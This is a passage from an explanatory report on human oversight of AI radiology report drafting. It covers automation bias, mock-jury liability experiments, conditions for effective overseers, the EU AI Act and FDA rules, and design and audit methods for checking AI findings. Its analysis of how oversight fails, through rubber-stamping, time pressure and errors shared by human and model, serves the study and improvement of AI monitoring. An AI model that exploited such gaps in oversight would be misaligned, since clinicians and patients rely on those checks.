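Even a small effort seems to discourage people from checking. Radiologists in the clot study could see a preview by moving the mouse, but on average they skipped it for about three in four alerts. Kunar's participants also skipped most of the requests they could have made by pressing one key. Making a request to an agent takes more effort than either.

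It is harder to show that workload itself reduces checking. In the clot study, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month after the software arrived, perhaps partly because of staffing changes. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7 hours, but that includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at the images. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive results on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance.

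Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software made the work more efficient without harming patients. They describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but report 30-day mortality of 4.3% before the software and 5.1% after. The rise can't be attributed to the software because more of the later scans came from emergency departments, but the figures are also weak evidence that heavier workloads did no harm.

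### Legal exposure

Radiologists also have to consider what happens if they overrule the AI system and are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues test malpractice cases on mock juries.

The main experiment appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI. The table combines results for the brain bleed case from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

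| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI system had found the cancer. Brown University reports that Bernstein's group calls this effect an "AI penalty". Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when told how often the system was wrong, which suggests many had assumed it was nearly infallible.

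Reading the scan a second time also made people less likely to fault the radiologist for an error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already available. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result, although the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

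These results give radiologists a legal reason to check before they reject a positive finding, but not before they accept one. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients face extra scans and anxiety as a result. A radiologist who doubts a reported bleed might order another scan even after a check suggests that the finding is false. The group's earlier chest X-ray experiment hints at this. Radiologists followed slightly fewer false AI results when told that the hospital wouldn't keep a record of those results.

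Radiologists face even less legal pressure to look again when the AI system finds nothing. If both the radiologist and the system miss the bleed, jurors seem no more likely to blame the radiologist than if there had been no AI. So the legal incentive to look again is weakest for the 12 missed cases in the opening example.

How much this affects real decisions is uncertain. The participants weren't real jurors deliberating over evidence, and both lawsuits involved a missed condition, so the results don't show how people would judge a radiologist who signed a false AI finding that led to harmful treatment. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that some countries leave liability to court-appointed experts instead of lay jurors.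 Those experts may be less impressed by an AI result. The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors when AI products harm patients.

On-demand checks could help or hurt a radiologist in a lawsuit. A stored request would prove that the radiologist took a second look, which mock jurors appear to value. But if the radiologist then wrongly rejected the finding, the same record would contain an outline of the bleed they missed.

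## What counts as meaningful human oversight

The sixth premise of the oversight argument is that a clinician can act on the result of a check, and a radiologist who signs the report usually can. In the lung-clot records, radiologists rejected some clots the software had flagged and reported others it had not flagged. But someone can have the power to overrule an AI system without being able to tell when they should. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to define what else that person needs.

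### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
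- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

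Pseudo-options don't give an overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term for options that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. Suppose a hospital sends the AI draft to the emergency department as soon as the scan ends. An hour later, the radiologist can delete an effusion that the AI reported wrongly, but by then a doctor may have put a needle into the patient's chest to drain it.

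A mask or slice view improves the radiologist's epistemic access, but only to the finding it shows. It doesn't give the radiologist more authority, time or motivation.

A radiologist can lack fitting intentions without having bad motives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the hiring software. A radiologist whose department counts reports per hour has a similar conflict, because every check leaves time for fewer reports. Some radiologists will also leave errors uncorrected if overruling the system requires a written justification and agreeing with it doesn't.

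On a common philosophical account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize their view by saying that an overseer is effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this account, a radiologist who had no way of knowing that a finding was false is not morally responsible for missing the error, even though they signed the report. The radiologist may still be legally responsible.

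People who oversee AI systems may feel this gap. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

### Measuring whether the overseer catches errors

The four conditions describe the overseer but don't measure results. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection task where the signal is an AI error. The overseer's sensitivity is how well they separate wrong outputs from right ones, and their response bias is how readily they call an output wrong. These are the same concepts as discrimination and threshold, applied to whether the system is wrong rather than whether there is an effusion.

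Whether masks appear to help a reader can depend on whether the measure is overall accuracy or false findings caught. In the earlier example of 100 reported effusions, masks raised reader B's overall accuracy, but B caught only 9 of the 20 false findings with masks, compared with 12 without them.

Whether B became a better overseer depends on the definition. *TechDispatch 2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard B improved slightly, making 15 mistakes instead of 16. But B is now a weaker safeguard for a hospital that relies on B to stop the AI system's false findings. Choosing between the two standards means deciding how much worse it is to report a false effusion than to delete a real one.

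*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. The clinicians who used the aneurysm overlay achieved synergy, but most of the experiments on heatmaps and written explanations found no clear sign of it.

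### The objection to requiring a human

Many rules require a human overseer without evidence that people can do the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and identifies three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, which an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others require that a person keep discretion over the final decision. The rest require "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and doesn't depend on it.

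Green argues that letting people overrule an algorithm, giving them explanations, and training them to verify its output do not reliably improve decisions. People tend to overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases, and explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In one evaluation of live facial recognition, London police judged computer-generated matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

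A human overseer who can't catch errors may make things worse, because their presence makes a faulty system look safe to adopt and gives its buyers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The objection applies to radiology, but less strongly for now. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments on prediction. A radiologist can look for the fluid on the scan, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also argues that overseers face an almost impossible task because agencies usually adopt algorithms that predict better than people do. That doesn't describe RadAgent, whose reports still contain many errors. This part of the objection will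 become stronger as report-writing models improve, because their errors will be rarer and may be harder to see.

A hospital could answer Green's criticism by testing whether its own radiologists catch errors when they check the evidence. If it buys a drafting tool because "the radiologist can always ask to see the evidence" but never runs that test, it is making the assumption that Green criticises.

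### Three radiologists

Examples make these conditions easier to judge. Suppose three radiologists each receive an AI report that falsely describes a left pleural effusion and omits a small lung nodule.

The first radiologist opens the report, requests a mask, sees a crescent behind the left lung and signs. They have causal power, and we assume they also have self-control and good intentions. Their epistemic access is poor unless they also turn off the mask and examine the density and shape of the band underneath. Even if they do that and delete the effusion from the report, they have overseen at most one sentence, and they have learned nothing about the nodule because nothing in the report prompted them to look for it.

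The second clinician reads the scan before opening the report, notes a thickened lining and a nodule, and then requests a mask because the report disagrees. They have better epistemic access because their own search covered places the AI system never mentioned. They can also use the mask to test their own opinion, but they may hold that opinion too firmly, as the veterinary radiologists did when they had answered first. A full reading also takes much of the time that the AI draft was supposed to save, so a hospital that bought the tool for speed may not welcome it.

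The third radiologist has the authority to change anything in the report but only ten seconds per case. Scrolling once through 300 slices at ten slices a second takes 30 seconds, without changing the window or making any requests. Sterz and colleagues warn that time pressure undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power too. This radiologist can delete the false effusion but has no good way to find out that it is false.

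On Sterz and colleagues' account, the third radiologist isn't morally responsible for the error, because they couldn't have known about it. Several people can share responsibility on this account, so a manager who set the pace and knew what effect it would have may well be responsible instead. Gaube and colleagues describe the danger as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means. The sixth premise therefore holds for the third radiologist formally but not in practice.

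### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI medical devices that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale, a category that includes most diagnostic imaging software. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds these measures into the product, specifies them for the hospital to put in place, or does both. If the provider builds in a button for on-demand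 checks, the hospital would still have to give clinicians time to use it.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column is an assessment of what an on-demand check could contribute.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Contribution of a mask or slice view |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Small, because one case reveals little about error rates |
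| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | None, and a persuasive mask could increase over-reliance |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Substantial, if the mask shows where the reported finding lies |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reason to override, but no authority to do so |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | None |

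Paragraph 5 applies only to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act has no such rule for medical scans.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final text of the Act, find that paragraph 4 reflects most of their conditions but is a loose collection of items. It includes both a specific stop button and a vague duty to make limitations understandable. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or low motivation. It covers the system's output but leaves out its input, and this omission matters if, for instance, a suspicion that a doctor writes on the scan request can sway the report.

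The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A radiologist with ten seconds per case could argue that they lack the necessary support, but neither article sets a minimum time.

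It is also unclear how a regulator would test compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm in a minute that a drafting tool lets radiologists request segmentation masks, but would need a reader study to find out whether radiologists who request them catch more errors.

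### When the EU rules apply to medical devices

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Even after that date, many products will be exempt at first. A manufacturer that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

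The Act divides the EU's existing product laws into two lists. Products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while those under Section B face similar requirements mainly through the product laws themselves. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

However, a new provision lets the European Commission limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Section A products where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It could therefore limit the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

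The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would revise the medical device laws and amend the AI Act's lists. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. If lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B, as they did with machinery, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

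Organisations that provide or use AI systems already have a related duty: they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Independent review in US law

US law uses a similar idea, but to decide which software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), first issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

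Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a medical device. The first is that its maker doesn't intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other three. The software must be for displaying, analysing or printing medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

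An AI system that analyzes CT scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well a radiologist can review its work, with or without on-demand masks. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects the 2026 guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

Independent review is still a useful standard for judging on-demand checks, and a segmentation mask falls short of it in two ways. A mask made only after the system writes the report wasn't part of the basis for the finding. A mask from a related model also isn't statistically independent, although the law requires only that the professional's review be independent. The unmarked scan comes closer on both counts, because the AI system worked from it and the radiologist can read it without help.

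The legal criterion also concerns what the software is for, not how well clinicians perform with it. A maker could therefore meet it with software that allows independent review, even if few clinicians have time to do one. The 2026 guidance partly addresses this. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under that approach, having only ten seconds per case would count against the radiologist's ability to review independently.

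### The case for checking each scan

Defenders of case-by-case oversight can point out that an AI system's errors reach patients one at a time, and that only someone who looks at a patient's scan before the report goes out can stop an error in that report. The radiologist also knows things that the system may not, such as why the patient came in, and can phone the ward or order an ultrasound. If one competent person has the final say, the patient also has someone who can answer for the decision.

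The evidence is strongest for errors that the reader can identify by looking at the images. The clearest examples come from the aneurysm overlay and the chest radiologists' careful checks of unexpected nodules.

The most convincing support for on-demand checks would come from a trial at normal working speed, with errors the AI system made on its own. Radiologists with the checks would have to remove more false findings, without deleting more real ones, than colleagues with the same reports and viewing software but no checks. A benefit that disappeared on busy shifts would count against relying on case-by-case oversight.

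### The case for dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI systems should mostly stop reading the same images together. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer too much and sometimes discount valid findings, so the combination often underperforms. If joint reading causes these errors, a better segmentation mask would not address the cause.

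Their alternative is role separation, which can take three forms. In two of them, according to Prahlada's *Beyond Assistance*, the AI and the doctor work in sequence, with either the AI or the doctor going first. The third is case allocation, which Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes as sorting scans by complexity and clarity, so that AI handles some, radiologists handle others and the two share the rest.

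In a hypothetical example, a radiologist has 400 minutes to read 100 scans, or 4 minutes each. If the AI system handles the 40 clearest scans alone, the radiologist has 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other 60. Patients benefit overall if the extra time prevents more harm than the system's unreviewed errors cause.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which AI predictions brought radiologists no average benefit, supports this view.

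The main difficulty is deciding which scans AI should read alone. If the system misses a faint nodule, it may classify the scan as clearly normal, and no radiologist will review it. On-demand checks can't catch this error because no clinician is there to request them. Rajpurkar accepts that the technology isn't ready. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he suggests independent certification bodies and says the conversation will change when AI can handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident.

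A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning scans to joint reading or case allocation. It would have to follow up the patients whose scans only the AI system read, since their missed diagnoses would otherwise go undetected. Evidence that radiologists kept accepting wrong findings even with good segmentation masks and enough time would further support role separation.

### The case for overseeing the whole system

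Some model faults can't be seen in any single case. If a model detects pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it, a radiologist could check a hundred of its findings, agree with all of them and never discover the problem.

A gradual decline is also hard to notice one scan at a time. Suppose a software update raises the share of effusions that an AI system misses from 12% to 18%. A radiologist who sees 20 effusions a month would expect about two misses before the update and three or four after it, a difference well within normal variation. An audit of 500 confirmed effusions would find about 60 misses before the update and 90 after. The first figure would typically vary by about seven through chance, so the auditors would probably notice the change.

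Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for monitoring a system over many cases and then retraining it, redesigning it or changing how staff use it. They place compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties, above this. In their example of software that detects bleeding on head CT, the radiologist who reviews the alerts is part of the work being overseen. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for declining performance. This arrangement covers the radiologist's errors as well as the system's.

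Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify the use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. For a hospital, the first step would mean showing that its radiologists can catch the tool's errors before relying on them to do so.

System-level oversight also has two weaknesses. An audit usually finds an error after it has reached the patient. It also needs reliable correct answers for comparison, and the lung-clot records show that even a large hospital dataset may contain none. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat real-time and systemic oversight as layers of one arrangement, and count a radiologist who corrects an AI report as part of the real-time layer.

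The balance between auditing the system and checking each scan depends partly on the kinds of errors AI systems make. If most errors come from a few repeated faults, such as mistaking collapsed lung for fluid, auditors who find one fault can prevent hundreds of errors. If most are one-off misreadings of unusual scans, an audit will find little to fix, and the patient depends on whoever reads the scan that day. To start learning which kind is more common, a hospital could have radiologists who haven't seen the AI reports reread a random sample of scans, then sort the system's errors by cause.

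## Design requirements for checks that support oversight

Seven requirements for on-demand checks follow from the failures described so far. Nobody has tested all seven together. For several, researchers have shown that the failure occurs but not that meeting the requirement prevents it.

| Requirement | Failure behind it | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Record the clinician's own reading before AI output appears | Readers who see AI output first follow more of its mistakes | Tests in related tasks, with mixed results |
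| Show the unmarked image beside the mask | Readers may judge the outline instead of the tissue | One feature of the aneurysm experiment, with no separate test |
| Ask whether the finding is present, and allow an empty answer | Many models outline whatever the request names | Tests on models, not with clinicians |
| Use a checking tool with different training data and known error rates | The tool can repeat the report's error | Reasoning from other pairs of models |
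| Check regions that the AI system called normal | Readers miss more disease when the software misses it | Reasoning only |
| Make it easy to reject or correct a finding | Effort and fear of blame favour agreement | A test of mask correction with three people |
| Log the request, the result and the final decision | Agreement records can't separate caught errors from rejected truths | Reasoning only |

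### Before the AI report opens

The radiologist's first reading could be a short checklist rather than a full report, with six important findings, such as effusion, nodule and lung clot, each marked present, absent or unsure. The AI report would then open with any disagreements highlighted. Going by the veterinary experiment, this step mainly protects the radiologist's independence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lists cognitive forcing among the measures that helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. However, 20 of the experiments used novices, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

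The AI system shouldn't see the first reading either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* describes a trial in which clinicians and a language model worked on the same cases. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. An AI system given the radiologist's reading of "no effusion" might just agree with it, and its answer would look like independent support.

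### The request and the answer

A segmentation request should leave open whether the finding exists. Among the training requests that Xie and colleagues wrote for HoloCT, one asks whether the target is present in the scan, and another asks for a mask "if present". *XFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to a task for chest X-ray models. Each instruction names an abnormality and a location, such as the left lung base, and the correct answer is an empty mask if the abnormality isn't there. A model can also decide whether a structure is present separately from outlining it. *Multi-head automated segmentation by incorporating detection head* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a structure is in a slice before it keeps any outline.

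Report sentences often mention findings that aren't on the current scan, such as an effusion that has since cleared. *EliSeg* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a sentence refers to a current finding. It still drew a mask for 14.2% of 600 mentions that shouldn't have had one, most often because the sentence described an earlier finding. A low rate of false masks isn't useful by itself, because some competing models drew fewer than EliSeg only because they could barely draw masks at all. Their overlap with the correct masks was 1.4 on a 100-point scale, compared with 60.8 for EliSeg.

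When a result is blank, the system should show whether the tool searched the scan and found nothing, could not assess the scan, or does not cover the finding.

When there is a mask, the unmarked slices should scroll beside it, and the radiologist should be able to see and change the window setting, which can change a lesion's measured volume. In an example from Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials* guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, one lung lesion measured 4.7 cubic centimetres when outlined in a soft-tissue window and 10.8 in a lung window.

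### Error rates for the checking tool

Different training data make shared errors less likely, but the radiologist also needs to know how often the tool is wrong about the finding in question. Basu and colleagues reported a Dice score as the main result for their effusion tool, but that score doesn't show how often a tool marks fluid where there is none.

*Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (2023) gives more useful figures for a detection model. The model's sensitivity for effusion was 95.3% and its specificity was 87.6%, which give likelihood ratios of 7.7 for a positive result and 0.054 for a negative one. The paper also gives sensitivity and specificity for six radiologists, whose sensitivity for effusion ranged from 40% to 95.3%.

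Those figures cover all the X-rays in the test, but an on-demand check depends on how the tool performs when the report is wrong. A hospital could collect 50 false effusions from its report-writing model and run the tool on each. A tool that draws a mask for 20% of false effusions would do so in about 10 of the 50 cases, give or take three, and one that does so for 80% would draw about 40 masks. Fifty cases are enough to distinguish those two tools, but not to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%.

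The hospital should count difficult scans separately. Collapsed lung and thickened pleura blur the edge of an effusion, and less than about 300 millilitres of fluid may appear on CT only as a blurred angle at the back of the lung base (*A Semantic Segmentation Algorithm for Pleural Effusion Based on DBIF-AUNet*, 2025).

### Regions that the AI system called normal

A request such as "show the left lung base" should return every slice of that region, because a few evenly spaced slices can miss a shallow effusion. But radiologists have little reason to request a view of something they haven't noticed and the report doesn't mention, so the system should also select some regions for review.

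A review of negative scans could start with near misses, the negative scans with the highest suspicion scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the AI system missed disease on 12 of the 890 scans it called negative, or about one in 74. If six of those misses were among the 90 negative scans with the highest scores, a review of those 90 would include one miss for every 15 scans.

Concentrating on one finding can also make people miss another. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. A radiologist studying an effusion mask could overlook a nodule in the same way. A prompt to look elsewhere before signing might help, but no one appears to have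 tested this.

### Acting on the check and recording it

Clinicians should be able to reject a finding as easily as they accept it, and to edit its mask. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend DICOM SEG, a standard file format that, unlike a screenshot, keeps the mask linked to its original scan and allows later changes.

Some disagreements will remain after the check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends sending these to a second, independent clinician. Gaube and colleagues list delayed escalation and confusion about when to intervene among the risks of AI-supported head CT reading. A button that sends the case to a colleague could therefore sit beside the accept and reject buttons.

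The log should store the radiologist's first reading, the exact request, the tool's version, the mask and slices it returned, the viewing time and the final wording. The viewing time has to be exact, which it was not in the lung-clot records. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* advises buyers to make access to such logs a condition of purchase.

### The effusion request under these rules

Suppose two patients each have a grey band behind the left lung, one from a small effusion and the other from a thickened lining. The radiologist reads both scans and records "no effusion" for each. The radiologist then sees the AI reports, which both describe a small left pleural effusion.

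The radiologist asks whether there is fluid around the left lung. In both cases the tool returns a mask, together with its record on effusions that the report model describes: it masks 95% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. As in the earlier examples, 80% of reported effusions are real, and the radiologist's own reading rejects 10% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones. If the three sources make independent errors, the odds of an effusion are

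(80/20) × (95/20) × (10/80) = 2.4

to 1, a probability of 70%. With a tool that masks 80% of false effusions, the odds would be 0.6 to 1, or 37%. The same mask would then leave the finding more likely false than true, so the radiologist needs to see the tool's error rate along with it.

The 70% applies to both patients, and the radiologist can tell them apart only by looking again at the unmarked slices. In the patient with the effusion, the band measures about 10 Hounsfield units and is thickest at the back of the chest, as expected for free fluid. The radiologist accepts the finding, correcting their own mistake. In the other patient, the band measures about 45 units and looks the same on last year's scan. The radiologist rejects the finding with one click, which removes it from both the findings and the conclusion.

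Other false findings would be easier to remove. If the tool had returned an empty mask for the thickened lining, the probability of an effusion would have fallen to 3%. If it had returned a mask but the band had been too thin to measure, the radiologist could have reported a possible effusion and suggested an ultrasound.

### The cost in time

These steps use up some of the time that AI drafts save. According to figures from Nina Kottler based on eight million reports, drafts made radiologists about 20% more efficient for CT and 31% more efficient for X-rays (Hall, 2026, in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*). If efficiency here means reports per hour, a 12-minute CT report would now take 10 minutes, and a 2-minute X-ray report would take about 1 minute 32 seconds.

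Marking six findings at two seconds each would add 12 seconds, and two 30-second checks would add a minute. The CT report would still be 48 seconds faster than without AI. For the X-ray, a single check would take longer than the 28 seconds saved. These timings are guesses, but they suggest that checks could be routine for CT but would have to be rare for plain X-rays.

An independent first look at the scan may add more time than the clicks do. Most of the time saved by drafts would remain if it comes from radiologists dictating less. But if radiologists save time by searching the scan less, a proper first reading would cancel the saving, because the hospital was gaining speed by giving up some of its oversight.

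Efforts to reduce computing demands could also make checks harder. RadAgent runs on eight graphics processors, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that disabling rarely used tools would make it more efficient. The trained agent relies mostly on CT-Chat and the classifier, so a hospital that followed this suggestion might disable the effusion tool that its radiologists need for checks.

### Will people skip the steps?

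The lung-clot study suggests that clinicians will often skip an optional check. A compulsory first reading can also fail, because a clinician in a hurry can mark every finding "absent" and move on. The log would show this pattern only afterward.

The best answer to this objection is to require a first reading only for findings where an error would change treatment, and to open the evidence automatically whenever the radiologist and the report disagree. The check would no longer be strictly on request, but the experiments so far don't show that requesting the evidence has any value of its own. This design would still miss errors that the radiologist's reading and the report share, so it would also need the reviews of AI-negative regions.

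### Showing the system's uncertainty

The system could also help radiologists choose what to check by showing how reliable each answer is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a display, which Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. It sorts AI results for screening mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

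| | Sensitivity | Share of negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the uncertainty display | 95% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is large, but the article also gives the last sensitivity figure as 93%. Specificity, overall discrimination and the share of positive results that were correct showed no statistically significant differences, so some of the gain could come from readers being more willing to call mammograms suspicious. The cases also included far more cancer than a screening clinic would see, since about a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared contained cancer. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

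Earlier evidence on displaying AI uncertainty is less favourable. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A display can also do harm when the system is wrong but confident, because a "reliable negative" label gives the radiologist another reason not to look. For on-demand checks, using the uncertain zone to prompt extra checks would be safer than using the reliable zones to justify skipping them.

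AI confidence can also determine how a scan is read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes one such strategy from the Netherlands. In a retrospective test on more than 40,000 examinations, it reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. Unlike a display, this strategy doesn't depend on how a reader responds to a label.

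### Monitoring changes of mind

Some hospitals would have no existing AI monitoring to build on. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that ten participants weren't monitoring their AI tools, because many of their projects were at an early stage. A common monitoring method was to compare AI results with radiologists' reports, but when a radiologist accepts an AI error, this method counts the error as a success.

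A better method compares the radiologist's answers before and after each check with the correct answer. The correct answer could come from follow-up scans or from experts who haven't seen the AI output. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues developed:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers changed to right) / (wrong first answers where the AI was right)

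relative self-reliance = (right answers kept) / (right first answers where the AI was wrong)

A perfect radiologist would score 1 on both. In a hypothetical hospital, experts review 200 disagreements between radiologists and the AI system in each of two periods. In each period, the radiologists were wrong at first in 120 cases and the AI system was wrong in the other 80.

| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
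|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 84 of 120 | 20 of 80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Later period | 102 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The net number of corrected answers falls only slightly, from 64 to 62, but radiologists now accept twice as many of the AI system's errors. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would miss that increase.

The ratios leave out cases where the radiologist and the AI system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the radiologist relied on the system. Those cases include every error that both made, so experts should review a random sample of them too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes an audit in which clinicians and an AI model diagnose the same cases separately. In its example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095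 × 0.075), but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

A single hospital could detect a large overlap in errors, but it would rarely have enough cases to rule out a small one. The paper suggests rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the example's error rates, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

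### Rejection rates and masks that nobody changes

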